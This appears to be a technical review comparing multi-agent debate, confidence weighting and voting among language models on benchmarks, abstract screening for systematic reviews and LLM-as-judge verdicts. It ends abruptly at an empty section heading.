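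Suppose two different models debate, one right 80% of the time (four balls of five in the urn model) and the other 60% (three of five), and each reads both answers. The stronger model's expected accuracy falls to 77% and the weaker's rises to 63%. Their average stays at 70%, the same accuracy as breaking ties at random.

The average changes if one debater is harder to persuade. If the stronger one has 20 balls in the same proportions, it falls only to 79% while the weaker one still rises to 63%, so the average rises to 71%. If the weaker one has the 20 balls instead, the average drops to 69%. In this model, debate between different language models helps when the weaker one is easier to persuade.

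Choi and colleagues ran debates only between copies of the same model. To test "heterogeneous" agents, they gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles, such as doctor or mathematician. They also biased debate towards the truth by making agents keep any correct answer they gave. Average accuracy with Qwen then reached about 83%, but this method requires the answer key. Two practical substitutes, which nudged agents towards the current majority, reached at most 76.3%, below the plain vote.

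### Adding variety and confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept the theorem in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* but change two of its conditions. They too use copies of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They first changed how the starting answers were chosen, sampling ten and keeping five that included as many different answers as possible. With Qwen, the share of questions with at least one right starting answer rose from 79% to 91%. But this selection can turn a correct majority into a minority. If six of the ten answers are right and the other four are all wrong in different ways, the most varied five contain one right answer and four wrong ones. Reading those five would lower the share of right answers in the first example's urn from 60% to 40%.

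Their proof rules this out by assuming that a debate is at least as likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers. In the experiments, variety alone beat a five-answer vote on many benchmarks but scored about two points lower on the full MMLU with both models. Variety is also of little use on a two-category labelling task, which allows at most two distinct answers.

The second change is to have each agent state its confidence from 0 to 10, so that the others can give its answer more or less weight. In the urn, an answer now adds a fraction of a ball. Suppose three of five answers are right, with a weight of 0.8 each, and the two wrong ones have a weight of 0.4 each. Adding them raises the right share from 3 out of 5 to 5.4 out of 8.2, or 66%. Belief in the right answer rises on average as long as confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

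Small models' stated confidence is close to useless without training. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for confidence scores, and between 78% and 96% of their first scores were the maximum of 100. After debating hard arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B reported 98% confidence on average but was right 56% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues therefore trained the models first to match their confidence to their accuracy and then to use one another's scores. During training the models began to skip the discussion and give only an answer, so the researchers added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think".

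With both changes, debate beat the vote on all six main benchmarks with both models, by between 0.2 and 6.2 points. It also took far more computation. Five agents over five rounds, plus the extra candidates at the start, produced 30 answers per question, compared with five for the vote, and debate also required training. The comparison lacks a confidence-weighted vote over the trained models' first answers, which would show whether the agents needed to read one another's answers at all.

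Two debaters' confidence scores can in principle settle a dispute without further debate. Suppose A is 90% sure that an abstract belongs in a review and B is 70% sure that it doesn't. A's odds that it belongs are 9 to 1, and B's are 3 to 7. Multiplying these odds gives 27 to 7, or a 79% probability that the abstract belongs. This assumes that the scores are calibrated (answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time), that the debaters' errors are independent and that the two categories are equally common.

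With two debaters and two such categories, this rule always follows the more confident debater. That debater must therefore be right in more than b/(b + c) of the disputes, the same threshold that applies to a judge. The confidence scores should probably come from before the exchange. On hard multiple-choice questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that Qwen's confidence was 4.2 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones when agents revised alone, but only 1.4 points higher after debate.

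### Mixed teams against votes from the same models

According to Ferreira and colleagues, the explanation that earlier work supported most consistently was that debate gains come from mixing models. Hangfan Zhang and colleagues, for example, argued in 2025 for debate between different models, in a design called Heter-MAD. To tell whether such a gain comes from the debate itself, researchers have to compare the debate with a vote among the same mix of models.

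Ferreira and colleagues drew their teams from 19 open models. These ranged in size from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 109-billion-parameter Llama-4-Scout, and in age from the old Mistral-7B to the recent Gemma 4. They formed 80 teams of three different models, 30 of two models with one used twice, and 40 of four models with one used twice. That makes 150 debating teams, so the paper's figure of 230 seems to include the 80 voting groups that served as controls for the three-model teams.

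Each team answered 100 questions from each of four automatically scored tasks: arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge. The study compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote on nine independent answers, and a three-round debate among five agents with a vote on fifteen.

| Team | Debate | Vote | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 88.4% | 89.4% | −1.04 |
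| Two models, stronger one doubled | 83.0% | 85.7% | −2.68 |
| Two models, weaker one doubled | 79.8% | 81.4% | −1.63 |
| Four models, strongest doubled | 91.9% | 91.8% | +0.04 |
| Four models, weakest doubled | 90.5% | 90.0% | +0.56 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. The loss for three-model teams is small but well established, since a second set of questions gave −0.93. The 2.68-point loss is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from −5.33 to −0.65, so those teams may not have lost more than the three-model teams did.

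Debate clearly beat voting in one of the 20 combinations of team type and task, scoring 2.80 points higher on MMLU for four-model teams with the weakest model doubled. With 20 comparisons, this could be luck. It might also be because the weakest model supplied six of the fifteen votes, whereas in debate the other models could lead it to change its answers. But two-model teams with the weaker model doubled should then have gained too, and their estimated MMLU score was 2.13 points lower with debate than with voting.

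The debates did correct errors. In ten mixed teams, the average accuracy of the vote rose from 84.6% on the first answers to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed about level through five rounds. Agents switched from wrong to right nearly twice as often as from right to wrong. Real debates are therefore not quite martingales, and good reasons do seem to persuade agents. But the exchange raised accuracy no more than collecting the same number of separate answers did.

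The gap widened when Ferreira and colleagues weighted each vote by the model's accuracy when answering alone, leaving the three-model debates 1.35 points behind. The usual log-odds formula for weighting votes can go wrong when there are more than two categories. A model that is right 40% of the time on four-option questions does much better than chance, but ln(0.4/0.6) is negative, so the formula counts its vote against the option it chose. The version for K options, ln(p(K − 1)/(1 − p)), where p is the model's accuracy, gives the vote a positive weight of ln 2, or about 0.69.

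Two technical faults nearly distorted the comparison, in opposite directions. Long debates exceeded the amount of text a model could take in, so agents returned empty answers that the scoring program marked wrong. In the tests with copies of one model, fixing this cut debate's deficit from 1.84 points to 0.06. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, debate at first appeared to lead by 3.2 points because a limit on reasoning length had cut off many of the independent answers before they reached a conclusion. With the limit raised, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

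### When a pooled vote beats the best single model

Ferreira and colleagues recommend pooling votes from several small models because this "beats the best single model substantially". Kohli found that votes usually lost to the best model, as did Manrique and colleagues. These results seem to conflict because the studies counted different teams and used different baselines.

The claim rests on the cases where weak and middling teams improved most. In 19 combinations of team and knowledge task, a debate among three models scored at least 10 points higher than the best of the three alone. In those cases, the votes gained an average of 16.4 points, compared with 13.5 for debate.

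The best member, however, gave one final answer, while the vote used nine. A single small model also improves when it votes over several of its own answers. On MMLU, nine answers raised Granite-4.1-8B from 67% to 82% and Ministral-3-8B from 64% to 78%. The four weakest models in the study gained an average of 16 points this way. Part of the improvement probably comes from answers that the scoring program could not read. Llama-3.2-3B scored 17% with one answer, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and 45% with nine. A test of whether the mixture helped would compare the team's vote with a vote over nine answers from its best member.

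Pooling helps less when the models are strong. Qwen3.5-27B alone averaged 93.0% over the four tasks. Votes among three strong models averaged 93.2% and debates among them 93.7%, and no other type of team reached 93.0% on average. Someone who can run Qwen3.5-27B would therefore gain almost nothing from adding two models and eight more answers. Pooling is most useful to someone limited to small models of similar accuracy, which is also where Qiu et al. and Chen found that it worked.

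### Mixed teams that converge

Bertalanič and Fortuna compared mixed teams against a harder standard, a team of ten copies of the better model. Each mixed team had five copies of one model and five of another, and debated for three rounds. GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains questions from five difficult subjects.

| Mixed team | Task | Mixed debate | Debate among copies of the better model |
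|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Hard | 33.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Hard | 48.3% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B | GSM-Hard | 62.0% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B | MMLU-Hard | 48.0% | 62.0% |

Mixing lowered accuracy in three of the four cases and raised it by 22.7 points in the other. These are single runs on 100 questions per task, and the largest loss looks suspect. Before any exchange, only 19.3% of the GSM-Hard problems had a correct answer from at least one of the ten agents in the Qwen and Llama team. A single Qwen agent was right on 25.6% in the main experiment, so the mixed team may have had harder problems or a technical fault.

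Conformity was about as common in mixed teams as in teams of one model. In the last round, between 65% and 85% of agents gave the answer that had been most common among their peers in the previous round. That rate overstates the pressure to conform, because it includes agents who had held the majority answer all along. Only 22% to 38% of agents changed their answer in the last round. In the published table, more of them moved from wrong to right than from right to wrong in all four cases, although the paper's text has the opposite for MMLU-Hard.

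The loss of correct answers during debate is better evidence of harm. On MMLU-Hard, the share of questions that at least one agent in the Qwen and Llama team got right fell from 74.7% to 65.0% during the debate. When the agents revised their answers without seeing one another's, the share rose to 81.3%. Some of that rise may be due to chance, since ten agents trying different options will sometimes pick the right one, but this can't explain the fall. On nearly a tenth of the questions, debate removed the last correct answer, so no vote or judge choosing among the final answers could have recovered it.

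Models that reason at length before answering may be less prone to this. In a small test with ten copies of Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, at most 6% of agents changed their answer in any round. Debate raised accuracy on MMLU-Hard from 86% to 90%, compared with 87% when agents revised alone. On GSM-Hard, debate lowered accuracy from 73% to 72%.

### How far multiple-choice questions resemble labelling

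Multiple-choice questions and labelling tasks both require choosing one item from a short list, so votes and disagreements add up the same way in both. The mathematics tasks are less relevant because their answers are open-ended and models rarely give the same wrong answer. CommonsenseQA and MMLU, which are multiple-choice, are therefore better guides to labelling than the four-task average. For three-model teams, debate scored 1.61 points lower than an equal-cost vote on CommonsenseQA and 0.01 points lower on MMLU.

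Of the tasks in these studies, the most like labelling was one of Choi and colleagues' seven, picking the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses. Voting scored 48.7% with Qwen and 49.7% with Llama, no better than chance, and the debates scored between 44% and 54%. Because the models couldn't do the task, we can learn little from these results about how to combine them.

Labelling differs from these benchmark tasks in two ways. First, repeated sampling helps when a model's errors vary between attempts, as they do in a long calculation. A labeller that misreads a category will tend to misread it every time, so nine answers may add little to one, and debate would have a weaker vote to beat. Second, labellers work from written criteria. In the dispute over the master's students, one model could quote the rule that settles the matter, and the other could check it against the abstract.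 General-knowledge questions rarely come with such a rule, so these benchmarks may understate how much debate can help when the answer depends on a text that both models can read.

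## Screening abstracts: vote, adjudicator and debate on the same records

When people screen abstracts for a systematic review, dropping a relevant record does much more harm than keeping an irrelevant one. Someone will discard the irrelevant record after reading the full paper, but nobody looks again at a dropped record, so the review reaches its conclusions without that evidence.

Review teams usually have at least two people screen every record separately, then settle conflicts by discussion or by asking a third person. One screener alone misses many relevant records. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025), three researchers each screened 800 medical records and found only 72% to 78% of the relevant ones.

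Multi-model systems use the same arrangement, with a vote, an adjudicator or a debate in place of the third person. Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026), in *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews*, compared all three on the same records. Averaging the models' scores worked about as well as any other method they tried and cost a fifteenth as much as an adjudicator.

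### How the models scored a record

The 66,622 records came from 28 medical reviews in CLEF eHealth 2019, a standard test collection. Twenty reviews concerned treatments and eight diagnostic tests. On average, 5.8% of a review's records were relevant. The screeners were GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all small commercial models from 2024. The adjudicator was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model from the same year.

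Akinseloyin and colleagues turned each review's inclusion criteria into a list of questions. Each model answered every question "Positive", "Negative" or "Neutral" and gave a reason. BART, an older language model, converted the answer and reason into a number between 0 and 1 according to how positive the text was. The sum over all questions was the record's score. A reviewer could then read the records from the highest score down and stop after finding nearly all the relevant ones.

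The methods differ in how they use the three models' answers:

- The vote averages the three scores for each question. The paper calls this majority voting, but it counts no votes.
- In the debate, each model reads the other two models' answers and reasons once and may change its own answer. This gives three revised rankings, which a further version averages.
- The adjudicator as judge reads all three answers and gives its own, which replaces them.
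- The adjudicator as ranker grades each model's answer from 0 to 1. Each model's score is multiplied by its grade before averaging.

### Grading the answers instead of ruling on them

Suppose on one question model A gives a record a score of 0.9 and models B and C each give it 0.1. The adjudicator gives a grade of 1 to answers it accepts and 0.5 to those it marks as doubtful.

| Adjudicator's view | Vote | Ranker | Judge |
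|---|---|---|---|
| A is right | 0.37 | 0.33 | about 0.9 |
| B and C are right | 0.37 | 0.22 | about 0.1 |

The vote doesn't distinguish the two cases, the judge separates them completely, and the ranker separates them partly. Partial separation limits the damage when the adjudicator is wrong. If A was right and the adjudicator sided with B and C, the judge would put the record level with those all three models rejected. The ranker would leave it at 0.22, above the 0.10 of a unanimous rejection, so a reviewer would reach it sooner.

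The ranker's formula divides by the number of models instead of the sum of the grades, so a low grade can only lower a record's score. Giving low grades to B and C's rejections should raise the score, but it drops from 0.37 to 0.33. Dividing by the sum of the grades would give 0.50 when A is right and 0.26 when B and C are, a gap twice as wide.

The methods also differ in how finely they score. The published equations for the judge and for debate use only the one-word answer, not the reason. Five questions with three possible answers each allow only 21 different totals, so thousands of records tie. Akinseloyin and colleagues used the debaters' stated confidence to break ties, but some of the vote's advantage may still come from its finer scores.

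### Results and costs

Mean average precision (MAP) is higher when the relevant records are nearer the top of the list. "Reading saved" is the share of records left unread once a reviewer has found 95% of the relevant ones, minus the 5% that a random order would leave unread. The costs cover all 28 reviews.

| Method | MAP, treatments | Reading saved | MAP, diagnostics | Reading saved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
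| GPT-4o Mini alone | 0.395 | 46.4% | 0.271 | 42.8% | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash alone | 0.389 | 48.1% | 0.266 | 52.9% | $13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku alone | 0.290 | 43.0% | 0.182 | 40.7% | $70 |
| Vote | 0.462 | 60.6% | 0.341 | 68.0% | $111 |
| GPT-4o Mini after debate | 0.376 | 44.9% | 0.271 | 53.4% | $163 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash after debate | 0.402 | 50.9% | 0.276 | 57.3% | $139 |
| Claude 3 Haiku after debate | 0.419 | 59.9% | 0.286 | 54.0% | $224 |
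| Vote after debate | 0.456 | 58.9% | 0.328 | 57.9% | $304 |
| Adjudicator as judge | 0.427 | 51.7% | 0.284 | 55.0% | $1,613 |
| Adjudicator as ranker | 0.452 | 52.5% | 0.345 | 59.3% | $1,613 |

The published cost of the vote after debate is $526, but that total includes the cost of the models' first answers three times, whereas the table includes it only once.

The paper's summary describes voting as strong and cheap, and the figures support this. Voting saved more reading than any other method on both sets of reviews, and 12 to 15 percentage points more than the best single screener. The paper also says voting had the highest MAP on both sets, but the ranker scored slightly higher on the diagnostic reviews. A gap that small means little with only eight diagnostic reviews and wide variation among them.

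The ranker's second place holds for the diagnostic reviews, but on the treatment reviews the vote after debate did slightly better on both measures for about a fifth of the cost. The ranker was expensive mostly because its adjudicator was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which charged 47 times as much for input text as Gemini 1.5 Flash. A cheaper model could also have graded the answers.

Claude 3 Haiku's results suggest that a cheaper model might have been good enough as the adjudicator. In the debate, it received the same record, question and three answers as the adjudicator. Its revised ranking was about as good as the adjudicator's on three of the four measures and saved eight points more reading on the treatment reviews.

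Debate helped the weakest model most. Claude 3 Haiku's MAP rose by 0.129 on the treatment reviews and 0.104 on the diagnostic ones, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's rose by about 0.01 on each and GPT-4o Mini's fell on the treatment reviews. However, this pattern rests on only one weak model among three. Akinseloyin and colleagues suggest that how readily a model uses other models' answers matters more than its ability.

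Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in these systems, never screened the records alone in the study, so we don't know whether any of them beat it. The study also didn't compare the systems with several answers from one screener at equal cost. A much simpler method saved more reading than the ranker or any screener alone. It used text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) to rank records by how closely their text resembled the criteria, and it saved 55.2% of the reading on the treatment reviews and 60.0% on the diagnostic ones.

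Combining this similarity measure with each method's scores nearly eliminated the differences between methods on the diagnostic reviews, where they all saved between 69.0% and 70.8%. The judge and the debaters gained most, as we would expect if ties had been limiting their savings.

### Why this vote beat its best member

This vote averaged the models' scores, while most of the votes in earlier sections counted labels and did worse than the best single model. With averaging, a record that one model scores 0.9 and two score 0.1 still ranks above one that all three score 0.1, whereas a majority vote on labels would exclude both. Averaging only GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3 Haiku gave a MAP of 0.46 on the treatment reviews, the same as averaging all three models, even though Claude 3 Haiku was by far the weakest of the three.

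The models' scores also differed enough to be worth averaging, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.56. Akinseloyin and colleagues found that the three models' scores correlated much more strongly after debate. Claude 3 Haiku's revised scores were more like the other models' first scores than its own first scores.

Before debate, the vote saved 12.5 points more reading than the best single screener on the treatment reviews and 15.1 points more on the diagnostic ones. After debate, it saved 1.0 points less than the best debater on the treatment reviews and 0.6 points more on the diagnostic ones. The debaters had improved on average, but voting then added little.

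The paper's main text gives no example of a record that debate harmed, but an invented one shows how this can happen. Suppose Claude 3 Haiku scores a relevant study 0.9 and the other two models score it 0.1. The average of 0.37 ranks the study above hundreds of records that all three reject. If Claude 3 Haiku lowers its score to 0.1 after reading the other answers, the average drops to 0.1 and the study ranks among those rejected records.

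Lost diversity may not fully explain the decline, because the scores after debate were also coarser. Averaging the first answers without their reasons would show how much of the decline came from the coarser scores.

### How many votes should keep a record

When models give yes-or-no labels, requiring a majority to keep a record isn't always right. Suppose 5% of records are relevant, and three models with independent errors each keep 90% of relevant records and 10% of irrelevant ones.

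| Votes to keep | Chance that the record is relevant | Worth keeping if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.5% | any more than 0.03 false alarms |
| 2 | 32.1% | more than 2.1 false alarms |
| 1 | 0.6% | more than 171 false alarms |

If missing a relevant record is as bad as keeping an irrelevant one, keeping a record should require a unanimous vote, because relevant records are so rare. If a miss is four times as bad, two votes are enough.

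F2, a common measure for screening, builds in that ratio of four to one. It combines precision P, the share of kept records that are relevant, with recall R, the share of relevant records kept:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R).

In terms of counts, this equals 5 × hits / (5 × hits + 4 × misses + false alarms).

*SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) scored 22 open models by F2 on records for a review of automated literature reviewing. Its "strong pool" held the five best combinations of model and prompt, which used Llama 3.3-70B, Mistral Large, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-14B (with two prompts). A "lenient pool" held ten other combinations with high recall. F2 rose and then fell as the number of votes required to keep a record increased, because low thresholds kept nearly every record and high ones rejected too many.

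The published rates imply that 47 of the 1,800 test records were relevant, so we can convert them into counts.

| Rule for keeping a record | Relevant records found | Records kept | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 votes in the strong pool | 43 | 78 | 0.808 |
| 9 of 10 votes in the lenient pool | 44 | 86 | 0.803 |
| Either pool, recall above 95% | 45 | 100 | 0.781 |
| Either pool, recall of about 98% | 46 | 112 | 0.767 |
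| 3 strong votes or 4 lenient votes | 47 | 171 | 0.655 |

The best single combination, Llama 3.3-70B with explicit inclusion and exclusion criteria, had an F2 of 0.786. The vote beat it at the first two settings and lost at the other three. Even at its best setting, the vote would have fallen behind, with an F2 of 0.777, if it had missed two more relevant records. Zabaleta and Lin also chose the thresholds on the same records they used to score them, which favours the vote.

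For the actual review, they used the rule with the lowest F2 in the table because it missed no relevant records. Finding the last relevant record meant keeping 59 more records. Huotala and colleagues cite an average of 89 seconds for a person to screen a paper, so checking the extra records would take about an hour and a half. Many review teams would accept that, which means they consider a missed study far worse than four false alarms.

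The prompt mattered much more than the vote. Llama 3.3-70B scored 0.251 when the prompt contained only a general question. Adding the inclusion criteria raised the score to 0.497, and adding the exclusion criteria raised it to 0.786.

The best single model can also change when missing a relevant paper is worse than including an irrelevant one. On a sample of 1,726 software-engineering papers, Huotala and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026, had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.38, while the much older GPT-4o had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.64. Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly higher on the Matthews correlation, which gives misses no extra weight. On F2, which weights recall more heavily than precision, it would score about 0.42, against 0.61 for GPT-4o. The eight newer models missed 59% of relevant papers on average, compared with 49% for seven older ones.

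### Keeping a record if either model wants it

When two models disagree about a record, an obvious way to break the tie is to keep it. Sanghera and colleagues tested this rule and its opposite, keeping a record only if both screeners select it, on pairs of models and on model-human pairs.

On the 800 records, 66 combinations found every relevant record, and the highest precision among them was 0.458. GPT-3.5 Turbo alone achieved the same result when the prompt strongly favoured inclusion. On the full set of 119,695 records, where relevant ones were much rarer, the highest precision for the combinations fell to 0.145.

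The "either" rule is weak because the more permissive model decides most disputes. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* when they screened 445 papers for studies carried out in the software industry. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated almost any claim of relevance to industry as a sign that the study took place there. Keeping every paper that either Gemini or GPT-4.1 mini selected would have left 228, whereas the human screener kept 33. The researchers instead added Claude Haiku 4.5 and required all three models to agree, which left 43 papers. Cohen's kappa with the human screener was 0.77, compared with 0.133 under the "either" rule.

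### What the disagreements are about

Mäntylä and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in six software-engineering reviews. They mainly compared models with people, and their table covers 108 disagreements.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inference about the topic | 36 | Taking a paper on testing AI for one on using AI to test software |
| Topic present but not the main focus | 23 | Keeping a paper that mentions time pressure only as motivation |
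| Unclear boundary of a term | 19 | Deciding that Volvo Trucks is not part of the software industry |
| Information missing from the abstract | 13 | Dropping a paper on estimating effort that doesn't mention expert judgement |
| Too much weight on a keyword | 8 | Keeping a diabetes study because it mentions open-source software |
| Human error | 5 | Two people overlooking a study of time pressure and improvisation |
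| Criteria combined wrongly | 4 | Requiring two criteria when either was enough |

Some of these causes led the models to disagree. GPT-4.1 mini kept papers that mentioned time pressure only as motivation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly dropped them. Gemini sometimes reasoned correctly about an exclusion criterion containing "not" but reached the wrong decision, while GPT-4.1 mini applied it correctly. A second model can expose mistakes like these. But both models kept several papers on testing AI that the criteria explicitly excluded, and a method that acts only on disagreements would have missed those errors.

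Mäntylä and colleagues recommend defining criteria more precisely and having models judge each one separately, with ordinary code combining the results. Huotala and colleagues tested both ideas on eight models from 2026. Judging criteria separately lowered average recall from 0.41 to 0.38, since one wrong answer can exclude a paper.

Rewriting the criteria had mixed effects. One criterion combined a rule about research methods with requirements on language and peer review, and the models' agreement on it was only 0.475 on Gwet's AC1. When the researchers made "Written in English" a separate criterion, the models agreed perfectly on it, but their agreement on the methods rule was still only 0.416. In another review, one rewritten criterion gained 0.61 in agreement and another lost 0.61. The researchers rewrote criteria for seven reviews, which they had picked because they were difficult, and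 average agreement across them rose from 0.847 to 0.866. The models still missed 83% of the relevant papers, down from 88%.

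## Marking answers right or wrong: when discussion misleads and when it helps

Checking another model's answer is a labelling task with two categories, "correct" and "incorrect". Developers use these verdicts to score benchmarks and to reward models in training, where rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Two studies from 2026 had models discuss their verdicts, with different results. In one, small models argued until they agreed, and every group was less accurate than its best member. In the other, by Elasky and colleagues, a stronger model's criticism improved a weaker judge's verdicts in three of five pairings.

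### Small judges with the official answer in front of them

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models as judges. They came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 families, dated from 2024 and 2025, and had at most 14 billion parameters. Each judge marked 64,824 answers as right or wrong, one from Qwen2.5-32B and one from Llama-3.1-8B for each of 32,412 questions in mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. A program determined the correct verdicts by comparing each final answer with the official one.

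The judges also saw the official answer, so they mostly had to compare two answers. A judge that marked every answer "correct" would have scored about 68%.

| Method | Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 89.55% |
| Best vote of three | Phi-4, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 89.61% |
| Best debate | three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.04% |

The vote beat Phi-4 by about 40 verdicts out of 64,824. Laddha and colleagues say the lead is small because the top judges share most of their mistakes, as Kohli's nine models did.

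Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the reference verdicts used to score the judges. About three-fifths of Phi-4's errors were on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Six of the judges, with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% on it when they had room to reason. It would be odd for such different models to stop at nearly the same score when they only have to compare two letters. The program that produced the reference verdicts may have misread many of the answers, in which case no vote or debate could have scored higher. Laddha and colleagues accept that the program makes such errors but expect them to be rare.

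The debates used only models with up to 4 billion parameters, so it is unfair to compare their 87.04% with Phi-4's 89.55%. The right comparison is with Qwen3-4B, which scored 87.81% alone.

### How the debates lost accuracy

The debate procedure is called Reflect-Critique-Refine:

1. Three agents mark the answer separately and give reasons.
2. If all three agree, their verdict is final.
3. Otherwise each agent rereads its own verdict and the other two, looks for errors in all of them, and gives a revised verdict.
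4. Step 3 repeats until all three agree. After five rounds without agreement, the majority decides.

Laddha and colleagues ran two debates between different models and five between copies of one model. The copies differed only in how much randomness went into their answers.

| Team | Best member alone | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B | 87.81% | 84.52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.96% | 83.89% |
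| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.81% | 87.04% |
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 87.61% | 86.92% |
| Three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.91% | 78.01% |
| Three copies of Qwen3-0.6B | 76.37% | 75.59% |
| Three copies of Llama-3.2-1B | 65.53% | 62.96% |

The researchers blame what they call a persuasion vulnerability. When the copies of Qwen3-4B disagreed at first, incorrect reasoning from the others persuaded a correct agent in 35% to 40% of cases. The researchers argue that a one-word verdict gives the agents little to discuss, so the critique mostly conveys confidence, justified or not.

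That figure doesn't show that persuasion caused the loss. Laddha and colleagues describe a correct agent that gives way when it faces two opposing arguments, but that agent would already have lost a vote. Giving way changes the outcome only in comparison with using that agent alone. A debate does worse than a vote only if it overturns correct majorities. The study doesn't report how often that happened, how often wrong agents gave way to correct ones, or what a vote on the agents' first verdicts would have scored.

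Mixing models didn't solve the problem because the teams were so unequal. In the first team, Qwen2.5-3B working alone was wrong on 23% of answers and Qwen3-4B on only 12%, yet their arguments and final votes counted equally. Both mixed debates scored about one point above their members' average, so the weaker models probably gained something, but adding them doesn't help a designer who already has Qwen3-4B.

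We can also learn little about mixing model families from the first team, since all three of its members are Qwen models. Three teams that included Phi-4-mini ran with half the usual text limit because their debates were too long. They scored between 83.0% and 86.0%, again lower than their best members scored alone at the full limit.

Two features of the task may have made discussion especially unhelpful. The prompt for the first verdict told judges to look only at the final answer and ignore the student's reasoning. The prompt for later rounds left this out and asked for errors in reasoning, so the agents may have started to mark something other than the final answer. Long reasoning could also mislead a judge working alone. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 96.0% when it had to answer in a word or two and 85.5% when it reasoned first. When it reasoned,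 it tended to follow the student's plausible steps to a wrong conclusion. Reasoning helped on other tasks. It raised Qwen3-4B's score from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, where the student has to work out what a pronoun refers to.

### A debate among judges that beat a vote

Debate did better in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The judges in this study also read one another's verdicts and reasons and revised their own over several rounds. Debate was more accurate than a majority vote across several benchmarks and models. Hu, Tan and colleagues, who ran the study, also prove that debate increases the number of correct verdicts under their assumptions. Choi and colleagues' urn argument doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that debaters ignore one another's reasons.

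Their stopping rule uses the votes on all the items together. After each round, a program fits a mixture of beta-binomial distributions to the spread of the judges' votes, then measures how much this spread has changed since the previous round. The measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose that at most four of seven judges vote "correct" on 40% of items after one round and on 30% after the next. The gap is at least 10 points, so the debate continues. The debate ends once the gap stays close to zero, because further rounds would cost money and change little.

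A stable set of votes can still be wrong, because judges who share an error will settle on it quickly. The rule therefore saves computation but doesn't ensure accuracy. A method that beats a vote may still not beat the best single judge.

### A stronger critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues had a stronger model try to persuade a weaker judge, which had to decide without an official answer to consult. The tasks were 976 programming problems, where a correct program must pass hidden tests, and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce the exact output grid.

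The main baseline was consultancy, in which the model that wrote the answer defends it to the judge without an opponent. In the debates, a second copy of that model acted as critic. It could agree or disagree with the answer, and both sides then spoke for two rounds. The scores below are macro-F1 over the two verdicts. Those for Gemini, Opus and the smallest Qwen pair were derived from the published error rates.

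| Task | Answer and criticism by | Judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In the first three pairings, the critic mainly reduced how often the judge accepted wrong answers. The share of all items on which the judge did so fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share on which it rejected correct answers changed by less than three points.

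In one programming problem, a critic helped the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, catch an error. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or to report that this is impossible. The proposed program rejected totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge traced the examples from the problem statement, found that they worked and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, the judge tried three nodes, where the subtrees have sizes 3, 1 and 1 and add up to 5, and saw that the program would wrongly accept a smaller total.

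Debate's advantage over consultancy for this pairing depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt included an instruction to be suspicious of the answer's author, which lowered consultancy's score more than debate's. With a simpler prompt, consultancy rose to 0.77 and debate to 0.85, roughly halving the gap. Extra computation doesn't explain the remaining gap. When a second consultant also wrote and defended an answer, consultancy's score rose by a statistically insignificant 0.02 for this pair and fell by 0.06 for the smallest Qwen pair.

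### The first criticism and the rebuttals

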